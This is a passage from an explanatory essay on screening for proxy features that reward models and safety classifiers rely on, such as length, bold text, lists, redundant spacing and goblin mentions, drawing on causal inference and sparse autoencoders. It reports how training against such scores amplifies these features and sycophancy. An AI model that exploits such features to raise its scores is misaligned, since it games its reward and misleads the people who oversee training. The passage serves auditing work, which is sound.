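# Automated discovery of proxy features that reward models and classifiers exploit

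## What a shortcut is and what a screen has to establish

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score, which should rise with the quality of the response. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training in which a large language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. A safety classifier reads prompts or responses once a system is in use and returns a verdict on whether the text is harmful. Both substitute for human judgement, which is too slow and costly to obtain for every text. The intended attribute is what the score or verdict should measure, e.g. correctness, helpfulness or harmfulness.

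Reward models and classifiers both learn from labeled examples, in which other properties often accompany the labels. Preferred answers are often longer than rejected ones, and hateful posts often name the group they attack. A network can reduce its training error by relying on such properties. A shortcut, or proxy feature, is a property that changes the score but is not part of the intended attribute. Much of the early work on shortcuts examined one suspected feature at a time, usually length. A screen lists many candidate features, measures each of them and ranks them for closer examination. Candidate features are measurable properties of a text or of how the text came about. How well a screen can work depends on what it has to establish, and a phrase like "this reward model has a length bias" can mean at least three different things.

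### How a reward model and a safety classifier learn

The usual training material for a reward model is a collection of pairs. Each pair holds two responses to the same prompt, and a labeller has marked one of them as better. To turn such choices into numbers, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. In the form that Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives, every response has a score r, and the probability that a labeller prefers response A to response B is

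P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the formula gives A an 82% chance of being chosen. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same chance, because only the difference matters. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the labeller's choice. If the labeller chose A, the penalty is −log 0.82, or about 0.20. If the labeller chose B, it is −log 0.18, or about 1.70, and the training step raises B's score and lowers A's.

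In practice, the network is a language model with a small added layer that converts the model's internal state at the end of the response into a single number. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), for instance, describes reward models built this way from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Newer generative reward models first write a critique of the response, then derive the score from it. Neither design contains a definition of quality. The Bradley–Terry loss falls whenever the scores separate chosen from rejected responses, regardless of which property of the text the scores depend on.

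A safety classifier learns from individually labeled texts rather than pairs. A common loss is binary cross-entropy. If p is the classifier's probability that a text is harmful, the penalty is −log p when the label is "harmful" and −log(1 − p) when it is "harmless". At p = 0.9, the penalty is 0.11 in the first case and 2.30 in the second. According to *Defensive M2S* (2026), language models fine-tuned for this task have become the dominant kind of safety classifier since Llama Guard appeared in 2023. One widely used family is Qwen3Guard, whose 8-billion-parameter version was trained on 1.19 million annotated prompts and responses, as *The Forgotten Shield* (2026) reports. According to *SalamahBench* (2026), Qwen3Guard outputs a label (safe, unsafe or controversial), a category of harm and, for responses, whether the system refused the request.

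The mix of training examples also affects the verdict. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) reports that raising the ratio of safe to unsafe examples from 1:1 to 2:1 made the classifier more permissive, so its verdict on some borderline texts changed from unsafe to safe. A score therefore depends partly on how the training dataset was assembled, and a shortcut is one form of that dependence.

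### Length, formatting and the effect of training against the score

Length is the best-known shortcut. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained language models against reward models in three settings. To measure how much of the gain in score came from longer answers, they grouped answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared scores before and after training within each bin. On WebGPT, a set of human judgements of long-form answers, the score rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length. Length could not explain 2% of the gain there, 27% in a dialogue setting with synthetic labels and 53% on technical questions from Stack Exchange. They also trained models with length as the only reward. On WebGPT, the resulting model won 56% of comparisons against the starting model, compared with 58% for the model trained with the ordinary reward model. Language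 models simulated the human evaluators in these comparisons and may themselves favour length, so the bin analysis is stronger evidence.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on correct answers to school mathematics problems, comparing a concise version (171 words on average) and a verbose version (477 words) with an incorrect answer. An older model favoured verbosity, but several recent ones penalised it enough to score concise wrong answers above verbose correct ones. Fein and colleagues attribute this penalty to data that developers had curated against length. A screen therefore has to look for features that a model penalises as well as those it rewards.

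Formatting is the other familiar shortcut, and a reward model can learn it from very little data. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, took a preference dataset without bold text or lists and added a few pairs in which only the preferred response had this formatting. When such pairs made up 0.7% of the data, the reward model chose the bold version of a response 88% of the time, up from 57.5%. For lists, the same proportion raised the rate from 51% to 77.5%.

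A reward model can learn a shortcut even when its labels are unbiased. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) works through a toy case in which people care only about content, but the reward model receives a noisy measurement of content and an exact measurement of length. If content and length each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and the noise also has a variance of 1, the best linear prediction of what people want puts a weight of 0.43 on measured content and 0.29 on length. Length gets a positive weight because it carries information about the part of content that the noise hides. Padding an answer therefore raises its score by 0.29 per unit of length without changing its content.

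A weight of that size matters even in a model that is mostly right, because training against the score amplifies its effect. RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving far from the starting model. In the ideal solution, each response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(score/β), where a smaller β means harder optimisation. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses this formula, with β inverted, to study agreement with users' false beliefs. Suppose one answer in ten from the starting model contains bold text, bold text adds 0.5 to the score, and answers with and without it otherwise score alike. In a single Bradley–Terry comparison, that 0.5 gives the answer with bold text only a 62% chance of winning. Training at β = 0.5 multiplies the odds of bold text by e, raising its share from 10% to 23%. At β = 0.1, it multiplies the odds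 by e⁵, about 148, and the share reaches 94%.

In the same formula, the shift is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of the starting model's answers that have the feature. In this idealised setting, a feature that the starting model never produces therefore cannot be amplified. Formatting is vulnerable to amplification because models already produce it often and, as Zhang and colleagues remark, can change their format more easily than they can improve their content.

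OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a production case in which a reward designed to encourage a "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT tended to give higher scores to outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins. It did so in 76.2% of the datasets the company audited. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples with and without the Nerdy instruction, although the reward applied only to samples with it. Staff and users noticed the habit before anyone had looked for it in the reward. A screen should find such a preference in the reward before people notice its effects.

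### Association, reliance and warrant

The simplest of the three claims is that the feature is associated with the label in a dataset. Counting is enough to establish this, allowing for sampling error. In about 50,000 human comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users choose between two models' answers, Zhang and colleagues found that preferred responses averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160. This does not show that any reward model rewards length, and longer answers may simply be better.

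A scorer relies on a feature if the score changes when the feature changes and everything else stays fixed. The direct way to test this is to score a counterfactual pair, two versions of a text that differ as nearly as possible in that feature alone. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) defines the strength of a reward model's bias as the average difference in score between the versions with and without the feature, over many prompts. Zhang and colleagues built 200 pairs per formatting pattern by removing the pattern from responses that had it. A scorer unaffected by the pattern would choose each version about half the time. FsfairX-Llama-3-8B, a Bradley–Terry reward model, gave the higher score to the version with bold text in 95.5% of the bold pairs and to the version with emojis in 15% of the emoji pairs.

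A model may ignore a feature that is associated with the label in its training data, and may rely on one that is not. The reward model trained on preference data without bold text still chose the bold version in 57.5% of 200 pairs. The standard error is about 3.5 points, so this is a small effect just beyond what chance would explain, and it presumably comes from the underlying language model. In UltraFeedback, a dataset that GPT-4 labelled, exclamation marks appeared in 22.5% of preferred responses and 24% of rejected ones. Zephyr, a model trained on that data, nonetheless ranked the version with exclamation marks higher in 72% of edited pairs. Zhang and colleagues call Zephyr's results consistent with its training data, but their own counts for exclamation marks show the opposite association.

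A feature's association with the score is closer to reliance than its association with the label, but the model may still not rely on the feature. OpenAI compared outputs to the same problem with and without creature words. Outputs that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness, so the comparison could not isolate how much of the higher score was due to the word.

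Reliance also depends on the audit distribution, the texts used to measure it. Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, scored bold text higher across a broad mixture of prompts, but Wang and colleagues found a strong effect of lists only when they restricted the prompts to how-to questions.

The remaining claim, that the reliance is unwarranted, needs a different kind of evidence because it depends on what the score is for. Nobody objects to a reward model that responds to factual accuracy, but whether it should respond to length depends on the use. Singhal and colleagues concede that length may be a legitimate thing to optimise, since longer answers can be more informative. For an assistant that reads its answers aloud to drivers, the same preference would be a defect.

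Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, come as close as anyone to a statistical definition. They call a feature spurious if, given the prompt and all the other features, the expected true reward does not depend on it. But the auditor does not have the true reward. Preference data determine a reward at best up to an arbitrary constant for each prompt, and many reward functions can explain the same comparisons, so the data cannot fully determine which features are spurious and which are relevant. Lamparth and colleagues accept that anyone who sets out to remove a feature's influence is therefore declaring that feature spurious.

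Other projects make the same declaration in less visible places. *UNMASK* (2026), a discovery method for text classifiers, makes it in a prompt that asks a language model for surface patterns that are not logically necessary for the task. Wang and colleagues make it through their choice of judge, a language model or person whose verdict stands in for the intended attribute. They count a feature as a bias if it raises the score but the judge chooses the version with the feature less than half the time. Fein and colleagues state outright that length should not affect the score once correctness is fixed.

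Even a large survey would not settle whether a feature is part of the intended attribute, because it would measure only what people choose. The users of Chatbot Arena chose longer answers, but whether that makes length part of the intended attribute depends on whether the purpose is to please those users or to inform them. Asking experts does not settle the question either, because they can also disagree. In a study by Jafari Meimandi and colleagues, cited by Lamparth and colleagues, three psychiatrists rated identical responses under a shared rubric. Their agreement was between 0.09 and 0.30, where 1 is perfect, and interviews traced the differences to incompatible clinical frameworks.

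Safety classifiers raise the same issue, with higher stakes for the people in the texts. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) concluded that commercial moderation services rely disproportionately on words for social groups. The services over-flag texts that merely mention a group, including replies that argue against hate speech, and have difficulty detecting hateful texts that avoid such words. Most people would call that reliance unwarranted. But if the words were slurs and the platform banned slurs in any context, the same measurement would be evidence that the classifier works.

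### Causal roles

To say that a model relies on a feature is to make a causal claim. Epidemiologists and economists have long estimated causal effects from data in which nobody assigned the treatment, and their vocabulary is useful here. The exposure is the variable whose effect we want to know, the outcome is the variable it may affect, and the other measured variables are covariates. A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. The table shows five positions that another variable can occupy in such a graph when the exposure is a response's length and the outcome is its score.

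| Role | Example | What holding it constant does |
|---|---|---|
| Confounder (common cause) | length ← thoroughness → score | removes a distortion |
| Mediator (on the way from exposure to outcome) | length → number of examples → score | removes part of the effect itself |
| Collider (common effect) | length → selection for the audit ← score | creates a link that was not there |
| Instrument (reaches the outcome only through the exposure) | random word limit → length → score | discards useful variation and can amplify remaining bias |
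| Cause of the outcome only | polite greeting → score | removes no distortion but sharpens the estimate |

An adjustment set is the group of variables an analyst holds constant, and confounder selection is the choice of that set. *Confounder Selection* (Guo, Lundborg and Zhao, 2022) reviews the many competing rules for making it. A set is sufficient if, among responses that agree on every variable in it, length is unrelated to the scores those responses would receive at each possible length. The analyst can then compare long with short responses inside each group of similar ones and average over the groups, provided that every group contains both. On a graph, the set has to block every back-door path, which is a path from the exposure (here, length) to the outcome (the score) that starts with an arrow pointing into the exposure. Holding thoroughness constant blocks such a path in the table's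 first row.

Adjusting for an additional variable can introduce bias. Suppose that a writer's habits affect both length and the use of headings, while the topic affects both headings and the score (length ← habits → headings ← topic → score). Headings are a collider on this path, which is closed unless the analyst adjusts for them. Headings still correlate with both length and the score, as a confounder would, so correlations alone can't identify them as a collider. Guo and colleagues point out that no test on observational data can confirm that an adjustment set is sufficient, so some knowledge of the graph has to come from elsewhere.

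### The ranking question and the effect question

There are two ways to carry confounder selection over to the search for shortcuts, and they put the suspected feature in different places.

In the ranking question, the intended attribute is the exposure and the score is the outcome. Shortcuts are confounders because they distort the observed link between the two. Suppose correct answers score 1.0 higher than incorrect ones on average, but only 0.4 higher among answers of similar length. Length then accounts for the other 0.6, which had looked like sensitivity to correctness. Repeating this calculation for each candidate shortcut ranks them by suspicion, and confounder-selection algorithms offer more refined ways to do this.

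In the effect question, the exposure is one suspected feature, the outcome is again the score, and every other variable, including the intended attribute, is a possible covariate. For example, long answers might score 0.8 higher than short ones overall, but 0.3 higher when correctness, formatting and topic are held constant. If adjusting for those three variables is enough to remove confounding, 0.3 estimates how much the score depends on length.

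The same feature can rate very differently on the two questions. The search by Wang and colleagues found that Skywork-V2-8B often gives higher scores to responses with redundant spaces between the words. Natural answers hardly ever contain such spacing, and there is no reason to expect it to go with correctness. It therefore barely distorts the link between correctness and score, and would come near the bottom on the ranking question. In the table's terms, it is a cause of the outcome only. It is still an easy shortcut for somebody who wants a higher score.

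The mapping is an analogy, and "confounder" is the first term that doesn't quite fit. A confounder would be a common cause of correctness and score, but the length of an answer seldom causes its correctness. More plausibly, able writers produce answers that are both longer and more often correct, which gives the graph correctness ← ability → length → score. Length lies on the back-door path in this graph, so holding it constant blocks the path, and the procedure works even though length is not a common cause. If correctness itself affects length, e.g. because failed derivations run long, then length is a mediator, and adjusting for it removes part of the total effect of correctness on the score. An auditor may want to remove that part, since any reward that depends on length can be exploited by padding, but the result is then no longer an estimate of the total effect.

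In medicine, the order of events usually helps to tell these cases apart. Guo and colleagues restrict their review to covariates that precede the treatment, such as a patient's age. The features of a finished text have no such order, and whether formatting comes before or after length depends largely on how one describes the writing process.

Treatments are also better defined than textual features. A dose of a drug is roughly the same in every patient, but a text can grow longer through padding, examples or caveats, and each may change the score differently. The framework of Lamparth and colleagues assumes that nearly every response has a counterpart that differs in only one feature, and they call this assumption fragile for natural language. Their standard example of a partly legitimate feature is length, which contributes directly through comprehensiveness and indirectly through hedging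 and sycophancy.

The intended attribute is hard to measure. An auditor who adjusts for correctness usually has only a judge's verdict, which contains errors. The arithmetic of the toy reward model above then applies to the audit. Even if the score depended on true correctness alone, length would appear to have an effect, because it would help predict the true correctness that the verdict misses.

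Auditors have one advantage over epidemiologists, which is that a standard reward model's score depends only on the prompt and the response. A hidden cause can affect the score only through text the auditor already has, so any unmeasured confounders are properties of that text that nobody thought to measure.

### Why observe when one can edit

Epidemiologists study observational data because experiments on people are slow, costly or unethical. One objection is that these limits don't apply to a reward model. It can score any text at any time, so we could edit texts and measure how the scores change.

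Testing 2,000 candidate features by rewriting would take 400,000 rewritten responses at 200 pairs per feature, the number that Zhang and colleagues used. Using three rewriting models would raise this to 1.2 million. Wang and colleagues use three in their final checks so that one rewriter's habits are not mistaken for an effect. During the search, they handle a few hundred initial candidates at a time and use a single rewriter to save money. An observational screen scores an existing collection of responses once, and each further candidate then only has to be measured in those responses. The measurement can be trivial. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures length in characters, bold text by counting double asterisks, and overlap with the prompt as a ratio of shared tokens. Features that only a language model can recognise take more computation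 to measure, but still require no rewriting.

Human labels are scarcer than reward model queries. A query shows how an edit changed the score but not whether it also changed the intended attribute, and the original text's label may not apply to the edited version. Relabeling 400,000 rewrites would require an annotation effort several times the size of the Chatbot Arena dataset. Wang and colleagues use a language model as an explicit proxy for costly human judgement, so their result also reflects that model's preferences. An observational screen can use existing human labels.

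Some features cannot be edited in isolation. Fein and colleagues report that reward models respond to how closely a text resembles the style of particular language models. No single edit changes a text's style without also changing its wording. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that varying one attribute may cause many correlated changes, and they instruct their pipeline not to propose attributes whose removal would require major changes to the response. This is sensible for an editing method, but it leaves out diffuse features, which an observational screen can at least measure.

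Observation cannot establish that a model relies on a feature, because the sufficiency of the adjustment set remains an assumption. It also cannot assess a feature that never varies in the texts at hand, so it would probably have missed the redundant spaces. Wang and colleagues found them by mutation, when a typing error in one sampled response led their search to propose spelling mistakes, then doubled words, then extra spacing. It makes sense to use observation to rank the candidates and editing to test the top ones, with some edits reserved for features that ordinary text does not contain.

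## Building and measuring the list of candidate features

An observational screen ranks a list of candidate features, so it cannot find a feature missing from the list. The auditor also has to measure each feature in thousands of texts, and when a language model labels the texts, some of the labels are wrong. Candidates come from four main sources.

| Source | What it can express | What it misses |
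|---|---|---|
| Hand-written list | anything somebody has thought of, including facts about how a text came about | whatever nobody suspected |
| Descriptions proposed by a language model | properties with a short verbal description | properties the model does not notice or cannot put into words |
| Executable true-or-false rules | lengths, counts, word lists and combinations of these | topic, tone and meaning |
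| Sparse autoencoder on text embeddings | recurring differences in content and style that nobody had to propose | whatever the embedding leaves out, probably including correctness |

### Hand-written lists, proposals and rules

Hand-written lists vary greatly in length. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* examines five features of language models' answers, including length and structure. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) use 84 in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, including 28 for emotion and 23 for dialogue acts (what a passage does in a conversation, such as asking a question). Even a list that long has gaps, since none of its seven groups is devoted to formatting, which an automatic method they also ran turned up repeatedly in one of their two datasets.

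The simplest automatic method is to ask a language model to propose features. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) show a model one labelled pair at a time and ask for principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". Their algorithm merges similar principles, has a language model apply each one to many pairs, and counts how often the result agrees with the human label. To look for biases, they generated 400 principles from 1,000 pairs, picked out suspicious ones by hand and tested those on about 13,000 pairs. On Chatbot Arena, choosing the "overly lengthy" response agreed with the annotators 57% of the time, and choosing the response with a numbered list agreed 62% of the time on pairs where that principle applied. A principle that put neutrality before information agreed only 41% of the time on Chatbot Arena, but 58%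 of the time on PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and controversial topics.

These are raw agreement rates that don't control for other features, so some of the apparent preference for lists could be a preference for length. Findeis and colleagues claim only a correlation between principles and labels, and note that several sets of principles may explain the same data equally well.

*Dataset Featurization* (Bravansky, Kubon et al., 2025) proposes features without using labels. GPT-4o compares each text with five others picked at random and suggests five features that set it apart. The method merges duplicates and drops features present in fewer than 5% of texts. It then adds features one at a time, each time choosing the one that most helps a smaller language model predict the wording of the texts. On HH-RLHF, a dataset of human judgements of chatbot answers, a linear preference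 model built on 50 of these features picked the preferred response 68.1% of the time, against 68.9% for a model built on 14 features written by experts. On Reddit comments, the automatic list did better, with 67.9% against 65.9%. But a feature that helps predict a whole text does not necessarily change its score, and the 5% cutoff would probably exclude a shortcut that depends on a single rare word.

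Wang and colleagues' evolutionary search also starts with a language model's proposals, but revises them using the reward model's scores. In *UNMASK*, a language model writes each candidate as a short piece of code, which takes almost no compute to run on every text.

### Sparse autoencoders and preference data

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The individual numbers seldom correspond to anything a reader would recognise. A sparse autoencoder is a small network with an encoder that turns the embedding into feature values and a decoder that tries to rebuild the embedding from them. Only a handful of feature values may be nonzero for any one input, so the network rebuilds embeddings best when each feature captures something that recurs as a unit across the data.

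Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) apply this to preference pairs in *What's In My Human Feedback?*. For each pair, they subtract the embedding of response B from that of response A and train the autoencoder on the resulting vectors of 1,536 numbers. The autoencoder has 32 features, about four of which are active in a typical pair. The sign of a feature's value shows which response has more of it. Increasing the number of features to 128 did not improve label prediction and made a larger share of the features redundant, although the total number of distinct features still rose.

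The features have no names at this stage, so GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes what distinguishes the two responses. It repeats this with other pairs until it has five candidate descriptions. For each description, GPT-5-mini marks whether it fits A better, B better or neither in 300 further pairs. The correlation between these marks and the feature's values is the description's fidelity. Movva and colleagues take the description with the highest fidelity, and keep the feature only if the correlation is statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features passed. When they replaced the autoencoder with principal components, a standard way of summarising numerical data, only 4.9 passed.

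The test is easy to pass. With 300 pairs and 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough, and the mean fidelity was 0.33. The next step uses the feature's numerical values, so any effect it finds is an effect of those values. The name remains a hypothesis about what they represent. Movva and colleagues call the descriptions a starting point and recommend reading examples before relying on them.

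That next step is a logistic regression for each feature:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α + βz + γℓ)))

Here z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count between the responses, and α, β and γ are numbers fitted to the data. Because ℓ is in the equation, β describes how the feature relates to the choice among pairs with the same difference in length. Without ℓ, features that resemble length appear among the findings. Results are easier to read as win rates, so the reported figure is the predicted chance that A wins when A has more of the feature, minus the chance that A wins when B has more of it, with length held constant.

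Movva and colleagues tested how well all the features together predicted the labels. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen pair that A won above one that B won, where guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over five datasets, the features reached 0.672, and a reward model fine-tuned on the same data reached 0.766. The gap varied widely. On LMArena, the current name of Chatbot Arena, the features reached 0.700 and the reward model 0.716, but on HH-RLHF they reached 0.587 and 0.789. The reward model's advantage on HH-RLHF could come from quality or from shortcuts missing from the list, and the AUC does not show which. Movva and colleagues had removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, partly because embeddings are unlikely to encode correctness.

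The strongest finding on LMArena was that refusing lowered a response's predicted win rate by 31 percentage points, so a refusal won roughly 35% of the time against an alternative of similar length. In the pairs where the feature was most active, one response correctly declined a toxic request, and annotators overwhelmingly chose the other, which often complied. To test whether these pairs mattered for training, Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs with the largest values of the feature and trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%. Changes in accuracy on other subjects were within the margin of error.

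So the feature identified labels that strongly influenced the reward model. The experiment does not show how much of the original failure came from those 1,000 pairs, because reversing a label both removes the original training signal and adds the opposite one. It also cannot separate a preference against refusals from a preference for the content in the other response.

The sustainability feature shows how a real association can mislead. It comes from Community Alignment, a dataset in which a language model wrote four answers to each prompt under instructions to reflect diverse values. Answers that emphasised environmental sustainability had a predicted win rate 34 points lower. The examples suggest that annotators rejected these answers for being off topic rather than out of indifference to the environment. When one user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, the losing answer recommended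 renting or buying second-hand. When another wanted to build a first website, the losing answer began with web hosts that run on renewable energy. Indifference is also less likely because 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

A feature computed from the responses alone cannot represent "irrelevant to this prompt", so the autoencoder's closest substitute was the topic that the irrelevant answers shared. A reward model trained on these labels might likewise penalize responses about sustainability, even when the user asks about it. Movva and colleagues raised this concern but did not test it. When they added the prompt to the embeddings, it made little difference on average, but on HH-RLHF, terms that combined prompt and response raised the AUC from 0.647 to 0.674.

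The same example illustrates their distinction between measurable and expressed preferences. A measurable preference is a feature that differs between the responses in a pair, so annotators can choose for or against it. It depends on how the developers generated the responses, and an auditor can study it before anyone has paid for labels. An expressed preference is a feature that also predicts the labels. PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instructions, but PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differ mainly in tone, style and whether they engage with the question. Community Alignment's responses came from one model and differ mainly in content, such as luxury or budget recommendations. If a feature is missing from a screen's results, the annotators may have been indifferent to it, or the responses may never have differed in it.

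Movva and colleagues also compared their method with *Inverse Constitutional AI*, taking the top ten features from each on five datasets. With length held constant, 43 of their 50 features significantly predicted the labels, compared with 28 of the 50 principles from Inverse Constitutional AI. The principles missed the preference against refusals on LMArena and against sustainability on Community Alignment, and they tended to be general, such as answering the question with specifics. On one safety dataset, however, eight principles and only four autoencoder features stayed significant when both sets were included in the same regression, so an auditor with the resources for both methods has reason to run both.

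All of these features describe the data. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) instead places the autoencoder inside the reward model, so its features come from the model's internal state. GPT-4o then names each feature from the texts that activate it. One feature responds to structured, analytical content such as calculations and code, and another to ethical considerations. These features are closer to what the reward model computes, but their names need the same checking.

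### Candidates outside the text

Some useful candidates are facts about where a text came from. Verhoeven and colleagues tested several by measuring what reward models memorise. They trained the same small reward model 25 times on different subsets of the data, so that each preference pair was in the training set 20 times and absent five times. They measured how far the model had to memorise a pair by comparing its average success on that pair when it was in the training set and when it was absent. They then trained another network to predict these results from their 84 features and the datasets' records, and calculated how much each feature contributed to the predictions.

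In PRISM, the language model that had written each response was among the strongest influences. The reward models were not given its name, so they could only have identified it from the writing. They consistently favoured responses from certain language models. They did badly on unseen pairs in which the annotator had rejected a response from a favoured model, but much better once such pairs were in the training data. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models learned to associate each language model's idiosyncrasies with users' approval and memorised the exceptions. Fein and colleagues likewise found that reward models respond to model-specific styles.

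Authorship could not matter in Community Alignment, because a single model wrote all the responses. But reward models had particular trouble with unseen pairs from annotators with at most a secondary education, nearly all of whom had joined in a second wave of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between this group and the others in English proficiency or topics, and treat the result as an artefact of how the dataset was collected. However, Movva and colleagues found that the preference for lists over prose varies with education in the same dataset, so the result may reflect a real difference in taste.

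Both results are associations, as Verhoeven and colleagues acknowledge. People also tended to favour the language models that the reward models favoured, presumably in part because those models wrote better answers, so authorship is not a pure shortcut. If authorship ranks high in a screen, something in those models' writing affects the score, and the auditor still has to find out what it is.

In paired data, annotator and prompt topic behave differently from authorship because both responses in a pair share them. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the responses' scores, so topic alone can't make one response win, but it can change how much another feature matters. Wang and colleagues, for example, found a strong effect of lists only on how-to questions. The effect of a feature can also vary by annotator. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of the annotators in Community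 Alignment prefer paragraphs to lists, although annotators on average strongly prefer lists. For a safety classifier, which scores one text at a time, topic is an ordinary candidate feature.

### Errors in measuring a feature

Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 responses flatter the user, that flattery adds 1.0 to the score, and that the responses are otherwise alike. A language model labels them, flagging 80% of the flattering responses (its sensitivity) and leaving 95% of the rest unflagged (its specificity). It flags 800 flattering responses and 450 others, so only 64% of the flagged responses flatter the user. Of the 8,750 unflagged responses, 200 (2.3%) flatter the user. The difference in average score between flagged and unflagged responses is then 0.64 − 0.023, or 0.62, although the true effect is 1.0.

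The size of the loss depends on how common the feature is. The table shows results for the same labeller on features with the same true effect.

| Responses with the feature | Flagged responses that have it | Unflagged responses that have it | Observed effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 17% | 0.77 |
| 10% | 64% | 2.3% | 0.62 |
| 2% | 25% | 0.4% | 0.24 |

A screen that ranked these three features by observed effect would put the rarest last, purely because of labelling errors. For rare features, most of the bias comes from false alarms, because even a small error rate among the many texts without the feature can produce more false alarms than there are texts with it. The formulas in *Bias due to differential and non-differential disease- and exposure misclassification*, a study of vaccine effectiveness, likewise show that specificity matters most when few people have been vaccinated.

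In this example the labeller's errors are unrelated to the score. Such errors usually pull an estimate towards zero, though there are exceptions, as EFSA's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* notes. *Effects of Non-Differential Exposure Misclassification on False Conclusions in Hypothesis-Generating Studies* adds that, in the simple case, they make real effects harder to detect but don't make a feature with no effect more likely to pass a test. A screen with such errors is therefore more likely to miss shortcuts.

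Labeling errors that depend on the other variable in the comparison are more dangerous than random errors. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) simulates a drug trial with a true effect of 1.0 in which annotators label the outcome. Random errors reduced the estimate to 0.62. Labels from two annotators with higher overall accuracy, whose errors were concentrated in one arm of the trial, gave estimates of 0.37 and 1.43. A language model that labels flattery could make similar errors if it applies the label more readily to answers it would rate as poor, since those answers probably also have lower scores. Average accuracy across all texts would not reveal the problem.

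A larger dataset does not help, because the same proportion of labels stays wrong. The usual remedy is to have people check a sample and use the error rates they find to correct the estimate. In the flattery example, dividing the observed 0.62 by the difference between the two shares, also 0.62, recovers the true effect. But a random sample of 200 responses would contain only about four of the cases that the labeller missed. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), which examines regressions on AI-labelled variables, warns of this problem and recommends sampling separately from groups of texts in which the effect may differ. It also recommends hiding the outcome from the checkers, because people who can see it code the texts differently. The language model in that study made about 300 false positives and 2,600 misses, so checking only the flagged texts would have overlooked most of its errors.

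Without such a sample, an analyst can still test how sensitive the results are to errors in the ratings. *What Makes a Good Response?* (2026), a study of interview answers, did this with simulation extrapolation. This method adds noise to the language model's ratings, measures how the coefficients change, and uses the trend to estimate what they would be with error-free ratings. The most important predictor stayed the same, but some others lost statistical significance.

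Executable rules avoid random labelling errors, but a rule can fail to match its description. One rule that *UNMASK* generated for film reviews is meant to detect negative words such as "disappoint" and "terrible". It splits the text at spaces and looks for exact matches, so it misses "disappointing" and also misses "terrible" at the end of a sentence.

### Merging near-duplicates

Automatic sources propose the same feature many times in different words. Duplicates waste computation, fill the top of a ranking and distort any regression that includes them together. Suppose two candidates measure the same underlying feature, each with independent error. The feature has a variance of 1 and an effect of 0.5, and each error has a variance of 0.25. Either candidate alone gets a coefficient of 0.40. If both enter the regression, each gets 0.22, so a shortcut that should rank high may rank too low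 to be noticed.

Most methods merge candidates whose descriptions have similar embeddings. Findeis and colleagues group the principles into clusters and keep one at random from each. They warn that with too few clusters, good principles may never be tested. Descriptions can also have nearly the same wording but opposite meanings, such as "uses lists" and "avoids lists". *UNMASK* therefore makes a second pass, which merges two rules only if they also apply to largely the same texts. On a dataset of online comments, the first pass reduced 1,695 candidates to 506. Checking the code left 418, and the second pass left 223.

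Some duplicates still survive. In a dataset of film-review sentences, two rules for negative adjectives applied to exactly the same validation texts, but *UNMASK* kept both because their descriptions were not similar enough. In another dataset, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, three of the final ten rules measure how many words the two sentences share.

Keeping only one member of each cluster also discards information. If the errors are independent, near-duplicates are repeated measurements of the same thing, and averaging them cancels some of the noise. In the example above, the average of the two candidates gets a coefficient of 0.44, which is closer to the true 0.5 than either candidate gets when used alone. Two labels from the same language model will tend to have correlated errors, so the gain would be smaller in practice.

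## Ranking candidates and choosing what to adjust for

Once every text has a value for every feature, an auditor can rank the features. Pharmacoepidemiologists, who study the effects of drugs in large populations, rank features on a similar scale. Health insurance databases contain thousands of codes for diagnoses, prescriptions and procedures, any of which may differ between patients who took a drug and patients who did not. Since 2009, many of these researchers have ranked the codes with the high-dimensional propensity score. A patient's propensity score is the probability of receiving the drug, given the patient's measured covariates. Treated and untreated patients with the same score have similar covariates on average, so comparing them removes confounding from those covariates.

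### The high-dimensional propensity score

The table lists the five steps as Tazare, Wyss and colleagues (2022) describe them in *Transparency of high‐dimensional propensity score analyses*, with a translation to the ranking question for reward models. In the translation, correctness replaces the drug and a high score replaces the illness.

| Step | In health records | In scored responses |
|---|---|---|
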